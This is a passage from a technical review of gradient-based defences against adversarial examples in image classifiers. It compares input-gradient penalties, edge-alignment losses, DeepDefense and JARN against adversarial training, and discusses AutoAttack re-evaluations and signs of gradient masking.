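Dividing all the network's scores by 100 makes the gradient 100 times smaller, but it also shrinks the margin and $\omega(\varepsilon)$ by the same factor, so the network is no more robust. The penalty can help only if ordinary training keeps the margin wide while the gradient shrinks, and if $\omega(\varepsilon)$ stays small. For a deep network, one can only estimate $\omega(\varepsilon)$ by sampling, so in practice the condition is a rough guide rather than a proof of robustness.

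### Double backpropagation and the early results

Training needs the derivative of every term in the loss with respect to the network's weights. The penalty is already a function of a derivative, so the program must differentiate twice. In double backpropagation, one pass of automatic differentiation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and a second pass differentiates through that computation to get the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights. For a toy network with a single weight $w$, output $wx$ and loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, the input gradient is $g=w(wx-y)$, and the derivative of the penalty $g^2$ with respect to $w$ is $2g(2wx-y)$.

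Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the technique in 1991 to improve accuracy on new, unattacked data. Ross and Doshi-Velez revived it as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, which is a weaker test than an attack on the defended network itself.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) penalises the derivatives of all the class scores instead of the derivative of the loss. The two penalties differ most on images that the network already classifies confidently. On these images the loss barely responds to the scores, so its gradient is close to zero even if the scores still change steeply with the pixels. A Jacobian penalty still acts on such images, but it needs one gradient per class.

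They applied the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, and measured the smallest change that DeepFool, an iterative attack, needed to alter the prediction. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the average size of this change from 1.21% to 3.42% of the image's norm, with no loss of clean accuracy. Their adversarially trained network reached only 1.23%, which suggests that this baseline was weak. They did not test against PGD.

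The penalty did worse in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019). Seck, Loosli and Canu trained three small networks on MNIST digits and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. With the strongest penalty, the networks averaged 45%, 6% and 30% accuracy under attack at $\varepsilon=0.3$. Adversarial training brought all three above 95%. Even the higher scores of the penalised networks were poor, because FGSM is a mild attack, and Seck and colleagues concluded that the penalty alone is not enough.

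Finlay and Oberman were more optimistic. They considered double backpropagation too expensive for large networks and estimated the size of the gradient from the change in loss after a tiny step along it:

$$\frac{L(x+\eta u)-L(x)}{\eta}\;\approx\;\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_2 ,$$

where $u$ is the gradient scaled to length one and $\eta$ is the step size. The penalty is the square of this estimate. The method added about 50% to the ordinary training time, and they trained an ImageNet classifier in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. They report that the penalty was competitive with adversarial training. The claim did not settle the matter, and five years later another group still found no earlier evidence of competitive performance on ImageNet.

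### The ImageNet result of 2024

That group was Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They returned to double backpropagation and the plain $\ell_1$ penalty, but used a modern network. Their training loss was

$$0.8\,L(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_1 ,$$

with $\varepsilon=4/255$. The division by $\sigma=0.225$ is needed because the network receives pixel values that have been rescaled by their standard deviation. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty has a weight of 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. To first order, it therefore prepares the network for an attack of 6/255, half as large again as the one in the main test.

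Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a Swin-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, with public weights pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it for another 100 passes through the dataset, which took about a week on eight graphics cards. For comparison they used adversarial training with three PGD steps per image, again from pretrained weights and with the best published recipe. Both procedures included strong data augmentation, such as blending two pictures and erasing patches, so "natural images" here means images without adversarial perturbations. The table gives the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at the three perturbation limits and the time per batch of images.

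| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

At the standard limit, the penalty gives 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and takes 63% of the time per batch, which is still about two and a half times as long as ordinary training. The two methods are nearly level at smaller limits, but the adversarially trained network was trained against attacks of size 4/255, and one trained against smaller attacks might do better there. The gap widens above 4/255, but under a 100-step PGD attack it stays below ten percentage points at every size tested, up to 32/255.

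The penalty lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points, almost as much as adversarial training does. With a stronger penalty, using weights of 0.6 and 1.4 instead of 0.8 and 1.2, robust accuracy rises to 52.48% and clean accuracy falls by another 1.5 points. That network also had 30 more passes of training, so the change in weights may not account for the whole gain in robustness.

On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and adversarial training reached 42.05%. The penalty's clean accuracy was almost eight points higher. This comparison is less convincing than the one on ImageNet because the adversarially trained baseline scores two points below the 2018 network of Madry and colleagues, and is labelled $\varepsilon=4$ in the results. If that means 4/255, the baseline was trained against attacks half as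 large as those in the test.

### Why the activation function matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results mainly to the activation function, the nonlinear function a network applies between layers. Most older image networks use ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which has a sharp corner at zero. Swin transformers use GeLU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. GeLU's graph resembles ReLU's with the corner rounded off.

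The corner hardly affects ordinary training, but it matters for the penalty, which depends on slopes. ReLU's slope is exactly 0 at $z=-0.01$ and 1 at $z=0.01$. A penalty measured at the first point doesn't reflect the steep part next to it, and no small change in the weights makes the slope change gradually. GeLU's slope rises gradually, from about 0.49 at the first point to 0.51 at the second, which gives the optimiser information about where the function is about to steepen. More formally, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty on it.

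They tested this on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. They took a pretrained copy and replaced every ReLU with a smooth function, either GeLU or SiLU. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained the network. They gave a copy that kept ReLU the same brief retraining. They then trained each version for 50 passes over the training data, with either the penalty or adversarial examples. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

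| Training | Activation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU adds 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty also lost most of its clean accuracy, which suggests that optimisation failed, not just that the prior gives little protection.

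Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, the penalty worked as well as adversarial training against changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. ReLU seems to become a problem when the penalty has to be strong enough for larger attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks collapsed when the initial learning rate was too high or when the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes, because the gradient's norm changes drastically at the start of training.

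### Checks for gradient masking

A method that shrinks input gradients may only disable gradient-based attacks. In their appendix, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues worked through published recommendations for testing defences. The penalised Swin-B had about 54% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 63.59% on adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, so its own gradients were useful to the attacker. Its accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as $\varepsilon$ grew. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based parts lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and a longer version of AutoAttack with further attacks lowered it by 0.08.

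These checks make severe masking unlikely, although the appendix gives no separate figure for the gradient-free Square Attack. The penalised Swin-B has no added component at test time, unlike the defences whose robust accuracy AutoAttack overestimated by several points. Still, nobody appears to have designed an attack specifically for this network.

Measurements of the loss around each image show a milder version of the weakness that the first-order argument predicts. At clean images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks have the same average gradient size and almost the same curvature. Along the path of an attack, however, the penalised network's gradient, curvature and loss all rise faster. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images. This would explain why it falls furthest behind adversarial training under large attacks,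 which move an image further from the clean image where the penalty is applied.

Penalising curvature directly might narrow the gap. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) estimates that training with explicit curvature penalties takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. Adversarial training with three PGD steps takes 3.9 times as much in the ImageNet comparison, so a curvature penalty would save little or nothing by comparison. The 2026 paper studies the stability of maps that show which pixels influenced a prediction, not robust accuracy, and it does not test the 2024 result.

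As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication or stronger evaluation of that result. RobustBench's figure for a transformer trained with a gradient penalty also comes from AutoAttack.

### Is the penalty one-step adversarial training?

For perturbations of around 1/255, penalising the input gradient is largely equivalent to training on adversarial examples, even though it generates none. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that training on batches made up half of clean images and half of the same images after an FGSM step is equivalent, to first order, to adding $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\nabla_xL\|_1$ to the loss. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks both ways at many strengths, and the curves for accuracy and vulnerability nearly coincided. Even adversarial training with seven PGD steps gave the same trade-off.

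The methods give different results for larger perturbations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer with FGSM examples at 4/255, and its robustness collapsed after 43 passes through the data. By pass 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. FGSM training measures the loss only at the end of one long step, so a network can learn to have a low loss there and a high one at other points within the limit. The penalised network did not collapse in 100 passes, and just before the FGSM-trained network collapsed, the penalised one was already 0.8 points ahead under a ten-step PGD attack.

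Both methods nevertheless assume that the label stays constant within a certain distance of each image. If the penalty added other knowledge, combining it with adversarial training should help noticeably. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their adversarially trained network for one more pass with the penalty applied to PGD examples, and robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%. One pass is a short trial, but the small gain is consistent with the methods largely duplicating each other.

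With double backpropagation, the classifier never processes an image perturbed in a harmful direction. The method therefore satisfies the attack-free reading of "without adversarial examples" and, apart from the stronger augmentation, the natural-images reading. Finlay and Oberman's version remains a borderline case because it takes a tiny step along the gradient.

### Replacing the uniform penalty with a covariance matrix

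The plain penalty treats all pixels alike and ignores how they vary together. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that, during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and they suggested that networks may need more knowledge specific to the data. The penalty can include such knowledge. In *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018), Roth, Nowozin and colleagues consider how much random noise $\xi$ with mean zero raises the loss on average. The noise's covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how strongly each pair of pixels changes together.

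Because the noise has mean zero, the first-order term averages out. The second-order term depends on the curvature of the log probability that the network gives to the true class, $\log\phi_y$. This curvature has two parts:

$$\nabla^2\log\phi_y=\frac{\nabla^2\phi_y}{\phi_y}-g\,g^\top ,\qquad g=\nabla_x\log\phi_y .$$

If the network's probabilities are correct, averaging the first part over the classes gives the sum of all the $\nabla^2\phi_y$. The probabilities always add up to one, so that sum is zero. Dropping it leaves the structured penalty

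$$\Omega_\Sigma=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top\Sigma\,g\big].$$

When $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared $\ell_2$ penalty on the input gradient. Other matrices penalise some directions more than others, so choosing $\Sigma$ means making an assumption about which changes the classifier should ignore. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have variance 1 and covariance 0.9. Then $g^\top\Sigma g$ is 3.8 for a gradient of (1, 1), which responds when both pixels brighten together, and 0.2 for a gradient of (1, −1), which responds to the contrast between them. The ordinary penalty is 2 for both.

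In their main experiments, Roth and colleagues estimate this matrix from attacks. At each training step they compute FGSM or PGD perturbations of the current batch and add the covariance of those perturbations to a running average. Two other versions use the loss gradients or their signs instead. These are still close to attacks, since the sign of the loss gradient is the direction of an FGSM step. The classifier itself trains on clean images, so the method qualifies under the natural-images reading but not under the attack-free one. The prior is also derived from data in an unusual way, because the matrix describes the network's current weaknesses rather than the appearance of natural images.

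The additional knowledge made little difference against standard attacks. Under a ten-step PGD attack of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.7% with the plain penalty and between 46.5% and 48.1% with the four structured versions. PGD adversarial training reached 57.8%, and its clean accuracy was no lower. At 8/255, with penalties weak enough to preserve clean accuracy, the plain and structured versions both fell to about the level of guessing. Roth and colleagues explain the similarity by noting that adversarial perturbations are correlated only over short distances, so their covariance matrix is not very different from the identity.

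A matrix with long-range correlations did help, though only in a test with random noise. Roth and colleagues drew 100 noise patterns for each test image and counted only the worst. In one version they computed the covariance from the CIFAR-10 training images, which requires no attack. Accuracy was 65.8% with the structured penalty, 57.9% after training on noisy images, 48.7% with the plain penalty and 46.5% for an ordinary network. This prior contains knowledge about natural images, but the noise appears to have had the same covariance as the penalty, which would have favoured the structured penalty. Their results under PGD cover only the matrices estimated from loss gradients and attacks, so they don't show whether the statistics of natural images would help against an attacker who searches for a harmful direction.

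## Steering the gradient towards image edges

Penalising the gradient's size assumes nothing about what pictures look like. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a hand-designed regulariser that assumes the evidence for a class lies at edges, where brightness changes abruptly. A robust network's input gradients trace the outlines in the picture, while an ordinary network's look like noise. The researchers asked whether training a network to have gradients that trace outlines would make it robust.

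### The edge loss

Two fixed filters, $g_u$ and $g_v$, estimate how fast the picture changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel. The sum of the squared estimates is the edge energy:

$$E(x)=|g_u*x|^2+|g_v*x|^2 ,$$

where $*$ denotes convolution, which applies the filter at every position. The loss compares this map with a class gradient, the derivative of the network's score $f_t$ for one class $t$ with respect to the pixels:

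$$L_{\text{edge}}=1-\frac{\nabla_xf_t(x)\cdot E(x)}{\|\nabla_xf_t(x)\|_2\,\|E(x)\|_2}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To choose the class $t$, the program squares the network's predicted probabilities, rescales them to add up to one, and draws a class at random with those probabilities. If the network gives three classes 60%, 30% and 10%, the program picks them with probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the classes the network predicts as likely get most of the training, whether or not they are correct.

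A row of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 shows what the loss controls. Central differences give the rate of change at each interior pixel, as half the difference between its right and left neighbours. At the second, third and fourth pixels the rates are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the edge energy is (0, 0.25, 0.25). A class gradient of (0, 1, 1) at these pixels has a cosine of

$$\frac{0.25+0.25}{\sqrt2\cdot0.25\sqrt2}=1 .$$

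A gradient of (0, 100, 100) also has a cosine of 1, even though it lets an attacker change the class score 100 times as much with the same perturbation. The loss therefore constrains the gradient's direction but not its size.

### Results on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same pretrained Swin-B and perturbation limit of 4/255 as for the gradient penalty, but trained for 128 epochs instead of 100. The table gives accuracies in percent, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack, and two correlations with edge energy. Each pixel of the saliency map is the largest absolute value of the class gradient across the three colour channels. Both correlations use logarithms and are averaged over 10,000 images.

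| Training | Clean | Robust | Saliency map and edges | Loss gradient and edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge loss | 76.80 | 35.02 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 51.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20 | 56.16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The edge loss achieves 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The adversarial training figure used here differs slightly from the 56.12% in the paper's main comparison. The edge loss lowers clean accuracy by 7.4 points, slightly more than either of the other methods does. The negative correlations in the first row mean that the ordinary network's gradients tend to be larger in flat regions than at edges.

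Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried two similar losses, and both failed. When they applied the cosine to the loss gradient instead of a class gradient, training made no progress, and the cosine was still 0.00 after 27 passes. When they applied it to the saliency map, training converged but the network was not robust. Its gradients were large at edges, as intended, but their sign flipped rapidly between nearby pixels.

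### Does the alignment cause the robustness?

Earlier work had mostly studied how robustness affects gradients, rather than the reverse. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, varied the strength of a gradient penalty and found that more robust ImageNet networks had gradients more closely aligned with the image. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) likewise attributes the clearer gradients of robust networks to adversarial training. By contrast, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to have interpretable gradients and concluded that interpretability is a crucial factor in robustness. Their penalty also kept the gradients small, so the edge loss better isolates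 the effect of gradient direction.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues show that adding the edge loss makes a network more robust. They infer that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but it is less clear that alignment with edges is the reason for the improvement.

The saliency variant shows that putting the gradient at the edges is not enough. In the five-pixel row, a gradient of (0, 1, −1) has the saliency map (0, 1, 1), which matches the edge energy exactly. The successful loss keeps the signs, so the same gradient has a cosine of 0 with the edge energy. Since edge energy is never negative, a high cosine requires most of the gradient at the edges to be positive. Brightening the edge pixels must then raise the class score whether the object is lighter or darker than its background, and the belief that class evidence lies at edges gives no reason for this.

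The requirement may instead help because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a gradient with one sign across a small region picks up much more of the variation between pictures than one with alternating signs. For the two neighbouring pixels in the structured-penalty example, a linear score with weights (1, 1) has a variance of 3.8 across pictures, while one with weights (1, −1) has a variance of 0.2. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move both scores equally far. For the second score to spread the pictures as widely as the first, its weights must be about 4.4 times as large, and the same attack then moves it about 4.4 times as far. If this explanation is right, the target helps because it is smooth and constant in sign, and a smooth map with no connection to edges might work as well. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report such a control.

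#### Gradients that all classes share

A network's decision depends on the differences between its class scores, not on any one score. If the scores are linear near an image, Etmann and colleagues show that the Euclidean distance to the nearest decision boundary is

$$\min_{j\ne i}\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|_2},$$

where $i$ is the predicted class. Adding the same function to every score changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this can alter the class gradients arbitrarily while the predicted probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient stay the same.

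A network could use this to satisfy the edge loss. Suppose one class's score has the gradient (0, 10, −10) at the row's three interior pixels, and another's has (0, −10, 10). Both gradients have a cosine of 0 with the edge energy. Adding 1,000 times the sum of the third and fourth pixels to both scores changes the gradients to (0, 1010, 990) and (0, 990, 1010), with cosines above 0.9999. The difference between the two gradients is still (0, 20, −20), so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before.

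The trained network cannot have relied on this shortcut alone, because its robust accuracy would then have stayed at zero. But the correlations suggest that the shortcut produced some of the alignment. In the networks trained with adversarial examples or the gradient penalty, the saliency map and the loss gradient correlate with edges almost equally. In the edge-trained network, the correlation is 0.61 for the saliency map but only 0.39 for the loss gradient, in which any part shared by all classes cancels out. The shortcut may also explain why the same loss failed when applied to the loss gradient, since a function shared by all classes cannot improve the alignment there.

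#### The size of the gradient

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report gradient sizes for the other three kinds of training but not for the edge-trained network. The first-order harm from an $\ell_\infty$ attack depends only on the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm. Moving the gradient to the edges can lower this norm a little. If a gradient of fixed Euclidean length covers a tenth of the pixels evenly instead of all of them, its $\ell_1$ norm falls by a factor of about 3.2.

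This is small next to the difference between vulnerable and robust networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average norm of 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one, a factor of about 100. The edge-trained network's loss gradient has therefore probably shrunk too, as a by-product of training. If so, the edge loss may be an indirect and less efficient form of the gradient penalty. Comparing the edge-trained network with one whose gradients are equally small but not aligned with edges would help to test this. Gradient masking could also account for part of the 35%. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, but the further checks for masking cover only the network trained with the gradient penalty.

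### An architecture that depends on edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think the result may matter most for network design. It is hard to imagine how to build a network that resists arbitrary perturbations, but a network that can use only the edge regions of an image is easier to imagine and might be robust after ordinary training. They leave the idea to future work.

The five-pixel row illustrates a possible benefit if the first layer computes edge energy and passes on nothing else. With a limit of 4/255, an attacker can change each central difference by at most 0.016. Where the row is flat, the energy rises from 0 to only 0.00025, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller. At the edge, the same change raises the energy from 0.25 to 0.266, an increase about 65 times as large. The layer suppresses perturbations in flat regions but gives much less protection at edges, and photographs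 contain many faint edges and textures.

The success of the edge loss is only weak evidence for this design. A score that adds up the edge energy of the three interior pixels has the gradient (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5) at those pixels, because darkening the dark side of an edge strengthens it just as brightening the light side does. The cosine similarity between this gradient and the edge energy (0, 0.25, 0.25) is 0. A classifier that depends on edges by construction can therefore do badly on the edge loss, and the gradients that the loss favours do not show that a network is detecting edges.

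Attackers can also use edges. *Almost for Free* (2026) shows that explanations of an ordinary VGG13, an older convolutional network, overlap with the edges found by a simple filter. The explanations come from a different method, so the overlap does not directly contradict the negative correlation for the ordinary Swin-B. The paper then adapts edge-detection filters to produce adversarial examples, using access to the network to tune the filter values on a small set of images.

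As of October 2026, nobody seems to have tested an edge-based architecture of this kind with AutoAttack at the usual ImageNet perturbation limit. *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025) reports that edge-based features are significantly more robust to adversarial noise than raw images. What this implies for a defence depends on whether the attacker takes the edge extraction into account.

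In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) instead obtained a dependence on edges from data. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it captures contours more reliably than textures. They trained a classifier for ordinary images to match both the true labels and the predictions of a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. Compared with an ordinary network, this classifier favoured shape over texture more strongly and coped better with high-frequency noise, but its clean accuracy was lower (69.7% against 73.9%).

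It was also more accurate under PGD, but Kihara and colleagues claim this only for perturbations up to 1/255, and they did not use AutoAttack. Classifiers taught by networks trained only on greyscale or black-and-white pictures gained less, so the benefit does not come only from ignoring colour. Because it depends on edges, the classifier kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the ordinary network did under strong pixelation, which breaks up contours.

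### DeepDefense

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, argue that edges are too narrow a target, because recognising objects also takes colour, contrast and texture. They instead align gradients with the features inside the network. For the features $F_i$ that layer $i$ produces, the loss is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\sum_i\beta_i\left(1-\frac{F_i\cdot\nabla_{F_i}L}{\|F_i\|_2\,\|\nabla_{F_i}L\|_2}\right),$$

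where $\beta_i$ sets the strength of the penalty at each layer. The target depends on features that the network learns from its training images, although a person chose the rule.

Lin and colleagues justify the method using its raw-pixel version. If the loss gradient points exactly along the image $x$, a small perturbation perpendicular to $x$ does not change the loss to first order. They set aside perturbations parallel to $x$, arguing that these tend to reinforce the signal. But when the cosine is 1, the loss rises fastest along $x$, so among small perturbations of equal Euclidean norm, scaling the image up increases the loss most. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker also need not stay perpendicular to the image, and the cosine does not constrain the gradient's size.

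The experiments used small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked only images that all the compared networks classified correctly. DeepDefense aligned the first three layers. The comparison also included an edge-focused regulariser called GAIE, for which the paper gives no formula. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and APGDT is a variant that pushes images towards particular wrong classes.

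| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial training | DeepDefense | GAIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42 | 53.17 | 77.86 | 70.26 |
| PGD | 8.28 | 24.62 | 74.57 | 62.44 |
| APGD | 0.12 | 42.52 | 57.82 | 33.79 |
| Square | 8.13 | 27.90 | 57.25 | 45.13 |
| APGDT | 0.00 | 28.04 | 19.35 | 15.42 |
| AutoAttack | 86.34 | 87.53 | 86.54 | 87.70 |

DeepDefense is much more accurate than adversarial training under PGD but less accurate under APGDT. It also loses more accuracy to Square Attack, which uses no gradients, than to PGD. Both patterns suggest gradient masking, and GAIE shows them too. The adversarially trained network loses slightly less accuracy to Square Attack than to PGD, as expected.

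The AutoAttack row cannot be a valid measure of robustness. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under every component attack, including targeted APGD (APGDT). Accuracy under AutoAttack therefore can't be much higher than under APGDT with the same settings, yet the ordinary network scores 86% under AutoAttack and zero under APGDT. Lin and colleagues state that they used identical settings across networks but do not list them, so readers cannot tell whether the AutoAttack run used a much smaller perturbation limit or failed outright.

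Even the alignment did not carry over well to new images. In the first layer, the average cosine was about 0.94 on the training images for both DeepDefense and GAIE, but on the test images it was only 0.54 for DeepDefense and 0.45 for GAIE. Lin and colleagues suggest that augmenting the training data might reduce the difference.

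## Letting a discriminator judge whether gradients look like images

Edge energy is a target that a designer chose in advance. Some years earlier, in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) had tried to learn the target from the training images. They too wanted to make a network robust by giving it gradients that loosely resemble the input image, as those of adversarially trained networks do. They measured the resemblance with a GAN-style discriminator, so nobody had to specify whether edges, colours or textures matter.

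JARN stands for Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks. "Jacobian" here means the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. "Adversarially" means that the classifier and the discriminator are trained against each other. Training does not involve searching for harmful changes to images.

### One training step

For each batch of labelled images, the program does the following:

1. It adds random noise to the images, drawn independently for each pixel value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
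2. It computes the ordinary classification loss $L$ and its input gradient $J=\nabla_xL$. The gradient has one number per pixel and colour channel, so it has the same format as a picture.
3. It passes the gradient through a small network, the adaptor $a$.
4. It gives the noisy images and the adapted gradients to the discriminator $D$, which returns for each one the probability that it is a real image.
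5. It updates the three networks.

The updates use a second loss, averaged over the batch:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\log D(x)+\log\big(1-D(a(J))\big).$$

If the discriminator gives a real image a 90% probability of being real and an adapted gradient 10%, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is −0.21. If it cannot tell them apart and gives both 50%, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is −1.39. Training updates the discriminator to raise $L_{\text{adv}}$ and the adaptor to lower it. It also updates the classifier to lower $L+\lambda L_{\text{adv}}$, which requires double backpropagation.

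Without the adaptor, the discriminator could too easily tell gradients from photographs, because their values have different distributions even when a gradient shows the outline of a frog. A discriminator that separates the two perfectly gives the classifier almost no signal to learn from. Chan and colleagues kept the adaptor very simple. It calculates each output pixel from the gradient's colour values at the same position, so it can recolour and rescale the gradient but cannot draw shapes, which have to come from the classifier.

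The prior comes from data, because the discriminator learns from the training images. JARN also trains "without adversarial examples" in the sense that it uses no attacks, but the added noise means it doesn't train only on natural images.

Chan and colleagues ran the full procedure only in the last quarter of training because they found this made the model about as robust as using it throughout. An epoch took 217 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 704 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

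### The reported results

Chan and colleagues report 98.1% accuracy on MNIST under both 5-step and 40-step PGD, with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Clean accuracy was 98.8%, so the attacks lowered it by only 0.7 percentage points. An ordinary network scored zero under both attacks, and adding noise to its training images did not help.

The results on the two colour datasets are less striking. The table gives percentage accuracies for a limit of 8/255. The last row shows results for JARN combined with one-step (FGSM) adversarial training.

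| Dataset | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.7 | 64.4 | 26.0 | 5.47 | 1.96 |
| SVHN | Random noise | 95.3 | 65.0 | 42.6 | 18.4 | 9.21 |
| SVHN | JARN | 94.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 37.7 | 26.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient penalty | 95.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
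| CIFAR-10 | JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, seven PGD steps | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, one step | 91.7 | 94.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | JARN and adversarial, one step | 84.8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

Much of JARN's apparent gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the noise. Noise alone gives 44.6% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack, and the discriminator adds only 5.4 points. On SVHN, the discriminator adds about 15 points.

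Chan and colleagues also conclude that making gradients resemble images gives more robustness than making them small. This comparison is doubtful because their gradient penalty was probably too weak to have much effect. It left clean accuracy slightly above that of the ordinary network, whereas the penalty that worked on ImageNet lowered clean accuracy by more than six points.

The most important pattern in the table is how accuracy changes with the number of attack steps. Going from 10 to 20 steps lowers the accuracy of the network trained on seven-step PGD examples by only 1.4 points, which suggests that the attack has nearly converged. JARN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost halves each time the number of steps doubles. If that trend continued, its accuracy would be about 4% after 100 steps.

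### The re-evaluation with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and ran it on dozens of published defences. Among the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13, including JARN.

Croce and Hein retrained the CIFAR-10 network with the published code. The retrained network had a clean accuracy of 93.79%, almost the same as the original's. At the same limit of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 0.26%, or 26 of the 10,000 test images.

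| Attack on JARN, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps (original evaluation) | 15.5 |
| PGD, 100 steps, five restarts | 1.89 |
| APGD on the usual classification loss | 2.06 |
| APGD, targeted | 0.53 |
| FAB | 58.13 |
| Square Attack | 71.43 |
| AutoAttack (worst case over the last four) | 0.26 |

Plain PGD with more steps and several random starting points brought the accuracy below 2%, so most of the drop did not require a new kind of attack. The gradient-free Square Attack was the weakest of all the attacks, so JARN lacks the usual symptom of gradient masking. A ResNet-110 in the same evaluation, trained with a substitute for the usual classification loss, is a clearer case of masking. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD on the usual loss but 0.00% under the targeted version.

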